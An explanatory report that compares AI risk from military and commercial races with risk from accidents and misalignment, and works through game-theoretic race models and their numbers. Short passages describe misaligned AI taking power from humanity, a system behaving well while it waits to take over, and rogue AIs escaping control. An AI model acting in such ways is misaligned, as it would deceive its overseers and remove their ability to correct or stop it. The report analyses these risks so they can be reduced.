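# Military and commercial rivalry as a source of AI risk, compared with accident and misalignment

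## Deliberate harm, accident and rivalry as a cause of both

People who study the dangers of AI usually start with the possibilities that someone may use an AI system to do harm or that the system may do harm nobody wanted. Military and commercial rivalry contributes to both. Rivalry here means competition in which each state or company fears what will happen if another gets ahead. It rewards building systems that can hurt an opponent, and it rewards speed, so developers spend less time and money on safety. Researchers use the term "race dynamics" when one competitor's haste gives the others a reason to hurry and cut back on safety too.

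The danger from military and commercial rivalry is hard to compare with the danger from a faulty or uncontrollable machine, because one can lead to the other. Rivalry is a reason people build and release dangerous systems, and a malfunction is one way those systems can then go wrong.

### The terms

Deliberate harm is harm that a person, company or state meant an AI system to do. The scale can be small, as when a scammer clones a relative's voice to ask for money, or catastrophic, as it could be if a terrorist group used AI to design a nerve agent or a pathogen. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers changed a system for designing medicines so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours, the system had generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons.

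Most of the literature calls deliberate harm "misuse", a term that can be narrower than it sounds. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's safety plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. It defines misuse as a user instructing a system to cause harm against the developer's intent. A weapon that kills the soldiers its maker built it to kill falls outside that definition, because the user and developer want the same thing. Any account of military rivalry has to include such weapons, so "deliberate harm" is the better term.

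An accident is harm that an AI system causes and no human intended. Accidents range from a self-driving car misreading the road and hitting a cyclist to an automated defence system mistaking a false alarm for an attack and firing on a nuclear power.

Misalignment, in which a system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend, is one source of accidents. An everyday example might be an assistant that gives a confident, persuasive answer although it has information showing that the answer is wrong. For the catastrophic case, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that a misaligned AGI could have reason to take power from humanity, since power helps with almost any goal. That would be a loss of control, meaning that humans could no longer correct or stop the system. Shah and colleagues separate misalignment from mistakes, in which the system does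 not know that its action will do damage. The difference matters to engineers because ordinary testing deals fairly well with mistakes, but a misaligned system may work against the people who test it.

Structural risk arises from the incentives and situations that AI creates, rather than from one actor's malice or one system's fault. A mild example is the erosion of privacy, since AI makes personal data more valuable and so gives firms reason to collect more of it. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) gives a much graver example. Nuclear deterrence depends on each state's ability to strike back after an attack. If AI allowed one state to track another's submarines and missiles, the exposed state might escalate first in a crisis, even if its motives were defensive, and a nuclear war could follow without any AI system firing a weapon.

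### Three ways of sorting the risks

Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued against the habit of dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse, because both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, when a person abused the technology or a system misbehaved. They cited a fatal crash in early 2018 involving an Uber self-driving car. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned that feature off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make their car look bad beside competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

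Zwetsloot and Dafoe propose imagining that one agent had behaved better, for example that the malicious user was less malicious or the engineer more patient. If the danger falls a good deal under this test, the usual remedies for misuse and accident will do. If it stays about the same because anyone in that position would have faced the same pressure, the cause is structural. AI changes the situation between competitors, as in the nuclear example, and competition in turn changes which AI systems people build and how carefully they build them. Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, knew that autonomous weapons carry a serious risk of accidents, but he could still see one reason the United States would adopt them, which was that adversaries had done so and gained an advantage from machine speed.

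Asking whether a given harm had structural causes is more useful than treating structural risk as a third category alongside deliberate harm and accident. The Uber crash, for example, was an accident with a structural cause. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post written with the researcher Jess Whittlestone, says the label could be reserved for risks in which structural causes are especially important, but that the category would then have vague boundaries.

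Negligence also fits badly into the division between accident and misuse. In the discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, the danger of human extinction or something comparably final), one reader took the post to mean that much of this risk may come from negligent but unintended events, which lie between the two categories. Rohin Shah, the lead author of the DeepMind plan, replied that the word "accident" need not excuse anybody. He pointed out that people blame Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes, even though they were accidents. That seems right, since people can be to blame for harm they didn't intend.

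*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) had already offered a finer classification, based on how a system became dangerous and whether this happened before or after deployment. The entries below are Yampolskiy's examples.

| How the system became dangerous | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | Military robots, drones and cyber weapons; sabotage by an insider | A hacker reverses a medical system's objective, so that it maximises cancer cases |
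| By mistake | Bugs; goals that do not match human values | A misheard or badly thought-out command |
| Environment | A program extracted from an extraterrestrial signal | A cosmic ray flips the one bit that kept the system friendly |
| Independently | A self-improving system develops goals of its own | A system behaves well for years while it waits to take over |

The grid cleanly separates deliberate causes from mistakes. Yampolskiy thought malevolence by design was the most dangerous kind, because a designer who means harm can also build in every other fault. *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) observes, however, that the grid aims to cover every path regardless of likelihood or severity, so it gives a cosmic ray as much space as the world's military drones.

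Yampolskiy's classification also has no place for motive. It shows that someone built a military robot on purpose or overlooked a bug, but not why they built the robot or why they were too rushed to find the bug. Competition between developers is not among the headings. Yampolskiy ended with the difficulty of telling a malevolent AI from a weapon that is only somewhat better than the last one, which his "on purpose" row cannot settle.

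Later work has still used his scheme. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of published AI risks, took it as the starting point for a causal classification, and Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) cite it for the labels they give their own four sources of catastrophe. Malicious use is the intentional source. Organisational risks, meaning accidents that arise from complex systems and careless institutions, are the accidental source, and rogue AIs, which escape human control, are the internal one. The AI race, meaning competition between nations and corporations, is the environmental source, a category that in 2015 covered alien signals and cosmic rays.

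This was an improvement, because the older grid left out motive. But the new list has no separate entry for war, which it covers in the chapter on the race. Dafoe's handbook chapter *AI Governance* treats great-power war as a separate danger. It puts racing under the erosion of values by competition, with safety as one of several values that competitors may give up.

### Why a race does not belong in a ranking with accidents

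A race kills people indirectly, through something like a pathogen, a crash or a war. Hendrycks and colleagues call all four of their risk categories "proximate causes", but their own scenarios show that this is a stretch for the race. In one, a company in a hurry saves money on information security, one of its systems leaks, and somebody with bad intentions gets hold of it. The harm comes from malicious use, and the race comes in several steps earlier. In another, a research team under pressure mistakes progress in AI capabilities for progress in safety and produces a system that nobody can control. They also describe autonomous weapons as a possible "on-ramp" to malicious use, accidents, loss of control and war. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung make the general point that race dynamics raise the chances of all kinds of risks.

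The difference is one of degree, since a poor safety culture is also a cause. But "malicious use" and "rogue AI" describe what happened in a given disaster, whereas a race can be an underlying cause of any of the three.

Listing rivalry beside malice and accident as a separate cause of AI disasters means counting some disasters twice. Suppose that ten disasters happen, four deliberate and six accidental, and that rivalry contributed to three of the deliberate ones and four of the accidents. The count is then four for malice, six for accident and seven for rivalry, a total of seventeen for only ten disasters. Rivalry ranks first, but its rank doesn't show whether attacks or accidents are the bigger problem. It would be more useful to know how many of the ten would have happened without rivalry. Surveys that ask experts to rank such causes have the same problem.

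Some accidents would certainly have happened without rivalry. Hendrycks and colleagues stress that catastrophes occur even when competition is weak, and cite the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, when the space race had largely died down, and the reactor explosion at Chernobyl a few months later. Another of their examples is less convincing, because rivalry can contribute to an accident by leading people to produce something dangerous, even if it doesn't make them careless. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military research facility in Sverdlovsk after a procedural failure and poor maintenance, and killed at least 66 people. Competition may well have had nothing to do with the poor maintenance, but it is hard to believe that the Cold War had nothing to do with the facility having anthrax.

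How risks are grouped also affects who works on them. Shah and colleagues group risks by remedy, and warn that their groups overlap and leave gaps. They exclude structural risks from their plan because these often call for new norms or institutions, which a developer can hardly supply alone. That is reasonable for a company, but it means a technical safety plan can be thorough without reducing the pressure to hurry. They say themselves that wider agreement on standards is needed to prevent a race to the bottom.

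### A hard case: the weapon that misidentifies

Suppose an army learns that its rival has fielded drones that choose their targets and fire without human approval. The army has a similar drone in trials and had planned to test it for another year over towns and farmland. The general staff cuts the remaining tests to six weeks because it expects to lose to machines that react faster than its soldiers can. A month later, one of the army's drones mistakes a group of farm workers carrying tools for an armed patrol and kills them.

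The army meant the drone to kill enemy soldiers, and their deaths would have been deliberate harm whether or not the war was justified. Nobody meant it to kill farm workers, so their deaths were an accident, even though the drone was built for deliberate harm. In Yampolskiy's grid, the drone therefore falls under "on purpose" and the farm workers' deaths under "by mistake". The deaths were not the result of misuse in the DeepMind sense, because the army used the drone as its developer intended.

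The deaths may not have been caused by misalignment either. If the drone pursued the goal its makers gave it but was wrong about the facts, they were a mistake. But if training had rewarded it for the number of targets hit, and it had learned to fire on anyone who roughly resembled a target, it was pursuing a goal the army never intended. The same deaths would then be a result of misalignment, though a witness on the ground could not distinguish this from a mistake.

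Rivalry helps to explain why the army had such a drone at all. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite militaries' pursuit of autonomous weapons, driven by fear that their opponents will develop them, as an example of structural risk. Rivalry also explains the six weeks. If a full year of tests would have exposed the fault, the workers died because the army hurried. If the fault would have slipped through anyway, rivalry explains why the drone was over the field but not why it erred, much as at Sverdlovsk.

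The cause was structural, by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, if a more careful officer facing the same rival would also have cut the trials short. If that officer would have looked at the rival's drones, found them few and unreliable, and waited, the fault lies largely with the judgement of the people in command.

The case is harder to classify if the engineers had warned that one in twenty of the people the drone killed would be civilians, and the staff had fielded it anyway. The staff still did not want those deaths, so by definition they remain accidental, but the distinction between deliberate harm and accident is weakest here. Rivalry makes such decisions more likely. Dafoe notes that a military in a tense race may be tempted to deploy systems that are powerful but not entirely reliable. Fear of defeat leads commanders to accept failure rates they would refuse when tensions are lower.

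None of this requires very advanced AI. Hendrycks and colleagues report that a drone operating without human oversight probably attacked retreating forces in Libya as early as March 2020. Loss of control requires a far more capable system, and in 2023 they wrote that AI systems were not yet advanced enough to contribute to every risk they discussed. Systems have since come closer to that level of capability. As of late 2026, AI agents can carry out long computing tasks, including attacks on networks, with little supervision, so a system with an unintended goal can do damage without needing a person to act on its advice.

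## Models of why competitors in a race cut safety

A military command that cuts a year of drone tests to six weeks may be acting sensibly from its own point of view. Economists and political scientists study such choices with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In most of their models of technology races, they look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor could do better by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium can still be terrible for everyone. Each competitor may fear a disaster but still gain an advantage by being slightly less careful, until together they run a large risk of that disaster.

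### Two teams and a lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that later authors keep using. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, representing its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

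The winner's AI then works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards that rival, so a team with e = 0 doesn't mind who builds the AI, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the leader's advantage Δ. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. If the follower lets it win, the follower can expect s(1 − e), the chance that the leader's AI works times what that outcome is worth to the follower. To overtake, the follower has to make up the gap by taking less care, so its own safety must be a shade below s − Δ. Since success would be worth 1 to it, s − Δ is also roughly what it can expect from overtaking. The follower would therefore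 rather overtake when

s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader can set its safety level s as high as Δ/e without giving the follower an incentive to overtake it. Because the leader is already winning, a lower level would only make its own AI more likely to fail. It therefore chooses s = Δ/e, or s = 1 if its lead Δ is at least e.

Suppose the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the follower would expect 0.4 from losing but nearly 0.5 from overtaking with a safety level just under 0.5, so it would overtake. If the leader drops to 0.6, the follower expects 0.3 either way and has nothing to gain by overtaking. The leader then wins, with a 40% chance of disaster. If enmity is 1, the same lead allows a safety level of only 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises to 70%. The follower never wins in this version of the model, but the leader lowers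 its safety level because the follower is willing to cut its own.

To get an average risk, Armstrong and colleagues let each team's capability fall anywhere between 0 and some maximum μ with equal likelihood. A large μ means that skill decides the race and skimping on precautions gains a team little. With two teams, small leads are more common than large ones, and a lead of Δ has probability density 2(μ − Δ)/μ². The risk at that lead is 1 − Δ/e if Δ is below e, and zero otherwise. When e is no larger than μ, the average is

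∫₀ᵉ (1 − Δ/e) · 2(μ − Δ)/μ² dΔ = e/μ − e²/(3μ²).

With μ = 2, this formula gives a risk of about 42% at e = 1 and 23% at e = 0.5, so halving enmity nearly halves the risk. With five teams instead of two, the risk at e = 1 rises to 67%. These percentages don't appear in Armstrong and colleagues' paper but are calculated from its general formula, which reduces to this one for two teams.

"Racing to the Precipice" suggests that rivals can lower e, the enmity between them, by building trust, sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims. They can also merge, which reduces the number of competitors. According to the paper, there is less scope for changing μ, the importance of capability relative to risk-taking, because it depends mostly on the technology, though funders could favour lines of research in which recklessness brings little advantage.

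### Whether it helps to know how a rival is doing

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the risk when each team knows only its own capability, and when no team knows even its own. Their formulas for two teams give the following chances of disaster (the percentages are again calculated for this report).

| Maximum capability μ | Enmity e | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
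|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about capabilities, including their own. A team in that position may be going to win anyway, in which case skimping on precautions would only raise the risk of disaster. A team that knows only its own capability skimps when it is weak, so the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak. When capabilities are public, the winner skimps whenever the runner-up is close behind, even if both are strong. For large μ, close races are more common than races between two weak teams, so public knowledge is the most dangerous case. The last row shows an exception, which Armstrong and colleagues also point out, that public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when μ and enmity are both low.

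"Racing to the Precipice" considers teams that don't know their own capability, on the grounds that researchers knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. That was a fair description in 2013. It is harder to defend now that companies constantly measure their systems against published tests, so the comparison between teams that know only their own capability and teams that also know their rivals' matters more.

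On that comparison, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, come to a different answer by changing one assumption. Armstrong and colleagues let the highest score win every time. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave room for luck. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, its chance of beating its rival is

exp(m·k₁) / [exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)],

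where m measures how decisive a lead is. A state that is ahead by 0.1 has a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, a 65% chance if m is 6, and a 99% chance if m is 50. As m grows without limit, the model turns into the one by Armstrong and colleagues.

With public knowledge, some states learn that they are far apart and compete less, while others learn that they are nearly level and cut their precautions drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the second effect is larger only when m is high. In the case they plot, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge until m reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that.

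Luck takes away the reward for recklessness in the same cases where public knowledge had made it tempting. In a tied race, giving up one percentage point of safety adds m/4 percentage points to the chance of winning. That is 1.5 points if m is 6, but only 0.25 points if m is 1, which is hardly worth a higher chance of disaster. The two papers therefore disagree less than they seem to. Both find that public knowledge is dangerous when a small lead decides the race, and how often that happens is an open question.

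Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that how decisive a race is can change during a project. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how far an extra month of work would get them. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb, and the race had become more decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues also expect a race to be highly decisive when the technology is a new version of an existing one. If so, developers who mainly enlarge and refine their existing AI systems are in a race where knowing that a rival is close does harm.

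The historical cases that Emery-Xu and colleagues use are uneven evidence. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 fits well. The United States learned from this public success that it was closely behind, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to a satellite project he had neglected. The missile race of the same period fits less well. The US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that public knowledge might have prevented the American build-up. But by their own figures the United States had only 40 missiles in 1961, when it learned that the Soviets had four, and more than 1,000 by 1965, so most of the build-up happened after the mistake was discovered. The case is also evidence of how many missiles a state built rather than how carefully it built them.

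Both models also reduce the race to a single choice of safety level. In a race that lasts for years, competitors can also use information about a rival to respond to what it does. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep developing a dangerous technology until each decides to stop for good. Past a certain point, each would prefer to stop if the other did. If a firm can see at once that its rival has stopped, both stop by the time the technology reaches a definite level. If it finds out too slowly, both may continue until disaster, because a firm that stopped would lose ground for a long time before its rival followed.

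Even so, faster detection doesn't always help. A firm that expects to find out quickly when its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first. Fudenberg and Koh find that when firms have only moderate trust in each other's rationality, speeding up detection can at first eliminate an equilibrium in which both stop early, but speeding it up further restores that equilibrium.

More transparency could make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on what it reveals. When a company publishes test scores, a rival can see how close the race is and may hurry out of fear. But the rival has a reason to pause if an inspector can confirm that the company has paused.

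### How safer technology can make a race more dangerous

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) argue in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft on international races for risky technologies, that better safety research can increase the risk. A state may deploy a weapon that it would otherwise have kept in the laboratory if the weapon becomes a little less likely to backfire, just as a driver with better brakes may drive faster.

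In one model, two states learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. Waiting has a benefit because a state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can no longer cause a disaster, but the rival may get there first.

In one case that Stafford and colleagues work through, one state starts ahead and enmity is fairly low (e = 0.3). If each attempt to deploy the most powerful version of the technology has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster, both states deploy it straight away. Between 17% and 20%, there is an equilibrium in which the state that is behind waits. Above 20%, there is one in which the leader waits too. Safety research that cut the risk per attempt from 21% to 16% would therefore make the race as a whole more likely to end in disaster,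 because both states would go ahead with attempts that the higher risk had deterred. Stafford and colleagues calculate the risk for the safest equilibrium available, so this result doesn't depend on pessimistic assumptions about how states coordinate.

The result is a poor argument against safety research. Once a technology is safe enough that both states would deploy it anyway, every further improvement lowers the total risk. Highly hostile rivals reach that point sooner because they showed less restraint to begin with. A partial improvement can raise the risk when it reassures competitors who had been holding back.

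Stafford and colleagues also disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about close races. In the Armstrong model, once the lead is below e, narrowing it always increases the danger. In the Stafford model, this is true when enmity is moderate or the follower is too weak to have much chance of winning. But a capable follower that badly wants to win may gamble on a technology it doesn't understand, and it becomes more careful if it catches up because it no longer needs the gamble. A policy that keeps a hostile rival just behind could therefore be riskier than one that lets it draw level.

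### Whether a greater catastrophe would slow the race

Most people would expect competitors to slow down if they thought the disaster at the end would be bad enough. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they would not. He considers two players who can each deploy an AGI. The first to do so, the Leader, pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and produces a prize V, of which the Follower gets a share S and the Leader the rest. With probability 1 − π there is a catastrophe that costs each of them D. Their expected payoffs are

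Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The term (1 − π)D is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it cancels when the player compares the two. The player prefers to lead whenever V is greater than I/[(1 − 2S)π], a condition that does not depend on the size of the catastrophe.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the winner gets a prize of 20, deployment costs 10, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, and each player loses 100 in a catastrophe. The Leader expects 16 − 20 − 10 = −14, and the Follower expects −20. Each would rather lead than follow, so they race, although both would be better off at zero if nobody deployed. If each player lost 1,000 in a catastrophe instead, the Leader would expect −194 and the Follower −200, so leading would still be better by 6.

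Tan's "suicide region" is the range of prizes for which players deploy at an expected loss. It widens as D grows, because a worse catastrophe raises the minimum prize that would justify deployment but not the minimum prize at which players deploy. Tan concludes that "warning shots", meaning serious accidents short of a final catastrophe, would not slow a race unless they led governments to change the payoffs.

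Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research, which neither firm controls, advances at a constant rate g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm's capability stays within what safety research can handle. Once it exceeds that level, a disaster can happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. Before a disaster, each firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate β with its rival's, so both firms gain when they advance together.

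Whether the firms race depends on the "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as unattractive as the actual, changing rate does. A firm at full speed gains 1 − g more capability in each unit of time than one that keeps pace with safety research. If both firms race, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When the effective hazard is below this amount, racing together is better for them than holding back together, and restraint can't last. A firm that slows down alone gives up more profit growth, (1 − g)α. When the effective hazard is above (1 − g)α, a leader does better to hold back for a while even if its rival never slows down, so it is no longer an equilibrium for both to race forever. Fudenberg and Koh call the alternative "pacing", in which the leader waits for safety research and its rival to catch up, and from then on both firms advance only as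 fast as safety research does.

Between the two limits, racing and pacing are both equilibria. In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, which puts the limits at 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profits, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing. It would gain from slowing down if it expected the rival to stop racing after catching up. The outcome depends on what each firm believes about the other, and no government has to enforce it.

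This more hopeful result has limits. If capabilities are already far ahead of safety research, the leader would lose too much by waiting, so it keeps racing. A firm that speeds up in secret can also build a lasting lead before its rival finds out. When the danger is moderate, pacing may survive only if that delay is short, which Fudenberg and Koh give as a reason for letting outside evaluators track a company's internal systems. Their proof that great danger rules out perpetual racing covers only the version of the model in which each firm sees the other's progress immediately. With any delay, racing by both firms remains a possible equilibrium at every level of danger, though under a weaker definition of equilibrium that allows threats a firm would not want to carry out.

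The catastrophe hits both competitors in both models, so sharing it can't explain why the deterrent disappears in Tan's. It disappears because Tan assumes that if one player holds back, the rival deploys its own AGI with the same chance of ruin, so holding back doesn't make the player any safer. He contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, in which a side that doesn't attack can expect to survive, and shows that a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive in that case. His formula for the nuclear case is the same as the one he gives for an AGI developer that deploys only when it expects to gain and keeps the whole prize. The two cases differ only in what happens when a player waits. In the model by Fudenberg and Koh, a leader that pauses lowers the danger for a time, because its rival is still behind, and the rival can respond by holding back too.

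Tan's argument also requires the two players' systems to be equally safe. He relaxes this assumption to describe a developer who thinks its own precautions are better than its rival's. In the example above, suppose a player thinks its system has an 85% chance of being safe and its rival's has an 80% chance. Leading is then better by 12 if catastrophe means a loss of 100, and by 57 if it means a loss of 1,000. Greater danger makes this player keener to go first, which Tan calls the "saviour's trap". The effect reverses for a player that could go first only by deploying a system with a 70% chance of being safe. That player would rather follow, and its preference grows stronger as the potential catastrophe gets worse. This is why danger restrains the follower in *Racing to the Precipice*, where overtaking always requires being less safe than the team in front.

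In Armstrong's model, as restated in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), a disaster affects all firms equally. Some older work instead assumes from the start that reckless developers bear the risk themselves. *To regulate or not* (2019) describes a race over rounds of development, few if success is near and many if it is far off. Developers who follow safety procedures pay a cost and move more slowly, while those who ignore them save the cost and move faster but take on the risk. This assumption fits a company whose faulty product drives away its customers, but it fits a loss of control poorly because people who had no part in the race would suffer too.

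Tan's main remedy would make the second kind of race more like the first. Developers would put up money before deployment and lose it if they deployed without independent safety certification, so the Leader alone would bear part of the cost. To match what a planner acting for both players would choose, the penalty would have to be twice D, which he admits nobody could pay if D were the harm from global ruin. He also suggests sharing the prize with the loser, who would have to receive 40% of it in the example where the harm from a catastrophe is 100.

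Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions currently seem closer to the commercial race, in which several AI companies earn money at once, release one system after another and can change speed. Tan's assumptions fit better if competitors believe that a single deployment will bring a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose their will on all rivals, and that a rival is ready to deploy the same day. Tan accepts that reliable monitoring could calm the earlier stages, when a leader can see that its rival is far from ready, but he expects it to set off a sprint near the end by whichever competitor sees that it is about to lose.

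### How far the models apply to real races

All this work assumes that a competitor can gain speed by giving up safety. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes the same assumption and cites Armstrong and colleagues among the many who have argued for it. But their model builds the assumption into the definition of a team's score. They show how much safety a team would give up if doing so made it faster. Whether giving up safety does make a team faster is an engineering question, and the answer may differ from one precaution to the next. A month of extra testing delays a release, while a tool that finds faults early may make a system both safer and quicker to build.

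Nobody has measured enmity on a scale from 0 to 1 either, or how fast safety research advances relative to AI capabilities. *Against racing to AGI* warns readers to trust only the order of the outcomes in its payoff tables. That order is enough to show that two players are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint. A figure like 42% also depends on exactly how much worse one outcome is than another. The models can show whether a change raises or lowers the risk, but even that sometimes reverses under different assumptions, as it does for public information and for close races.

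The models also simplify the competitors. They treat each company or state as a single actor that judges its chances correctly, so they can't represent cases like engineers switching off a car's emergency brake to impress a new chief executive. In both papers by Fudenberg and Koh, the firms know how the danger grows as they advance. Real developers disagree about this, and a developer that thinks the danger is small will race even if the danger is large. The basic models by Armstrong and by Emery-Xu and their colleagues count only the winner's precautions, but losers run dangerous tests too. When Emery-Xu and colleagues made the loser's precautions matter as well, both sides took less care, because each got only part of the benefit of its own caution.

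These models calculate the risk of accidents that rivalry makes more likely, and almost entirely leave out the harm that rivals may do to each other on purpose. "Disaster" in them means an accident. If a state wins the race and uses its new weapon, which works as intended, to conquer its neighbour, the outcome counts as a success. The conquest is reflected only in the loser's enmity, which gave it a reason to hurry. Players also cannot launch a preventive attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger later.

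## How competition between AI companies sets the pace

An AI company that reaches a powerful system before its rivals can take customers, investors and staff from them. The company keeps these gains, but if its hurry causes a catastrophe, everyone else shares the harm. It therefore has a reason to go faster than the companies would if they decided together.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how much competition speeds up research in an illustrative model of three companies. In Armstrong's model and many later ones, teams give up safety to win, but Gan holds each company's safety effort fixed and lets the company choose only how hard to push research. This is closer to what AI companies were arguing about in late 2026.

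### Three companies and a shared danger

The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can do the work of machine-learning engineers and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its computing power among serving customers, capability research (which makes its AI stronger) and safety research (which makes it less dangerous). Safety research gets 5%. At "full speed", capability research gets 50%, customers get 45%, and the takeoff lasts 18 months.

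A company's computing power doubles every six months whatever it does. Quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles the pace of research. But stronger AI also helps with the research, so the same computing power produces progress ten times as fast at the end of the period as at the beginning. At full speed, the companies take about 15 months to cover the first half of the capability scale and three months to cover the second half, where Gan places three quarters of the danger.

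The rate at which a catastrophe threatens at any moment is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × pace] × e^(−S),

where F is capability and S is the safety knowledge gained so far. The term h(F) is the danger of having a system of that capability in use, which mounts up month by month. The term k(F) × pace is the danger of training a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety knowledge reduces both, and a year of ordinary safety research cuts the danger at every later level by almost two thirds. Adding up λ over the takeoff gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of a catastrophe is

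P = 1 − e^(−H).

An H of 1.39, for example, means a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan is referring to catastrophe from misalignment, so the figure excludes deliberate harm.

Going slower gives a company more safety knowledge by the time it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends more months at each level. Gan calls the net reduction in H from one more month of delay the "value of a month", V. A company that waits a month gets its profits later, which costs it r, and it becomes less likely to win the prize of commercial leadership. Its own research also creates only a third of the industry's danger, so its delay lowers the danger it faces by only V/3. With N companies, waiting pays for one of them only if

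V/N > r + κ(N − 1)π/N, or V > Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here κ measures how much a month's lead improves a company's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the companies have at stake. Gan sets r at 0.25% a month, κ at 0.075 and π at one half. With these values, a company a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55% chance of the prize instead of one in three. The formula gives 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month.

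If a common rule set the same pace for all three companies, none would fall behind by waiting, and the whole reduction in danger would count. Waiting would then be worthwhile whenever V was above r, or 0.25%. A racing company therefore requires a month's delay to add 33 times as much safety as the three would require under a common rule. The table gives the results. One figure in it, the 37 months, is calculated from Gan's formula for arrival dates.

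| Case | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the danger from its own research | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| They choose separately, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets the pace | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
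| A common rule may delay the end by at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The shared rule that lowers the risk to 6% would nearly halt capability research for more than five years, and most progress in that time would come from growth in computing power. A rule that gained only one year would leave the risk close to 50%.

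### The prize and the part of the danger that others bear

The companies hurry because they want the prize and because others bear most of the danger they create. Gan measures how much each reason matters by removing it. If the contest is removed first, so that speed no longer affects who wins, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction achieved under the common rule. If each company first has to count all the danger from its own research, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for only the remaining 39% of the reduction. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest accounts for 65% of the reduction.

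Companies hurry because of the reward for speed and because they don't count all of the danger they create, and these two reasons multiply each other. A company that counts only a third of that danger needs only a third as much reward to make haste worthwhile. A policy that weakened either reason would therefore help a good deal, even if it left the other unchanged.

One such policy is to make the market less winner-take-all. In Gan's model, halving the effect of a month's lead on a company's odds lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. OpenAI's leaders have voiced support for a similar idea. In a statement of 30 November 2026, quoted in People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, they say they want many companies to succeed "rather than a race in which one company should emerge as the sole winner".

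OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that competition helps to prevent a concentration of power. But in Gan's model, each additional competitor makes the race more dangerous, because every company has more rivals to take the prize from and takes into account a smaller share of the danger. Both claims can be true, in which case adding competitors protects against one company's power but also speeds up the race.

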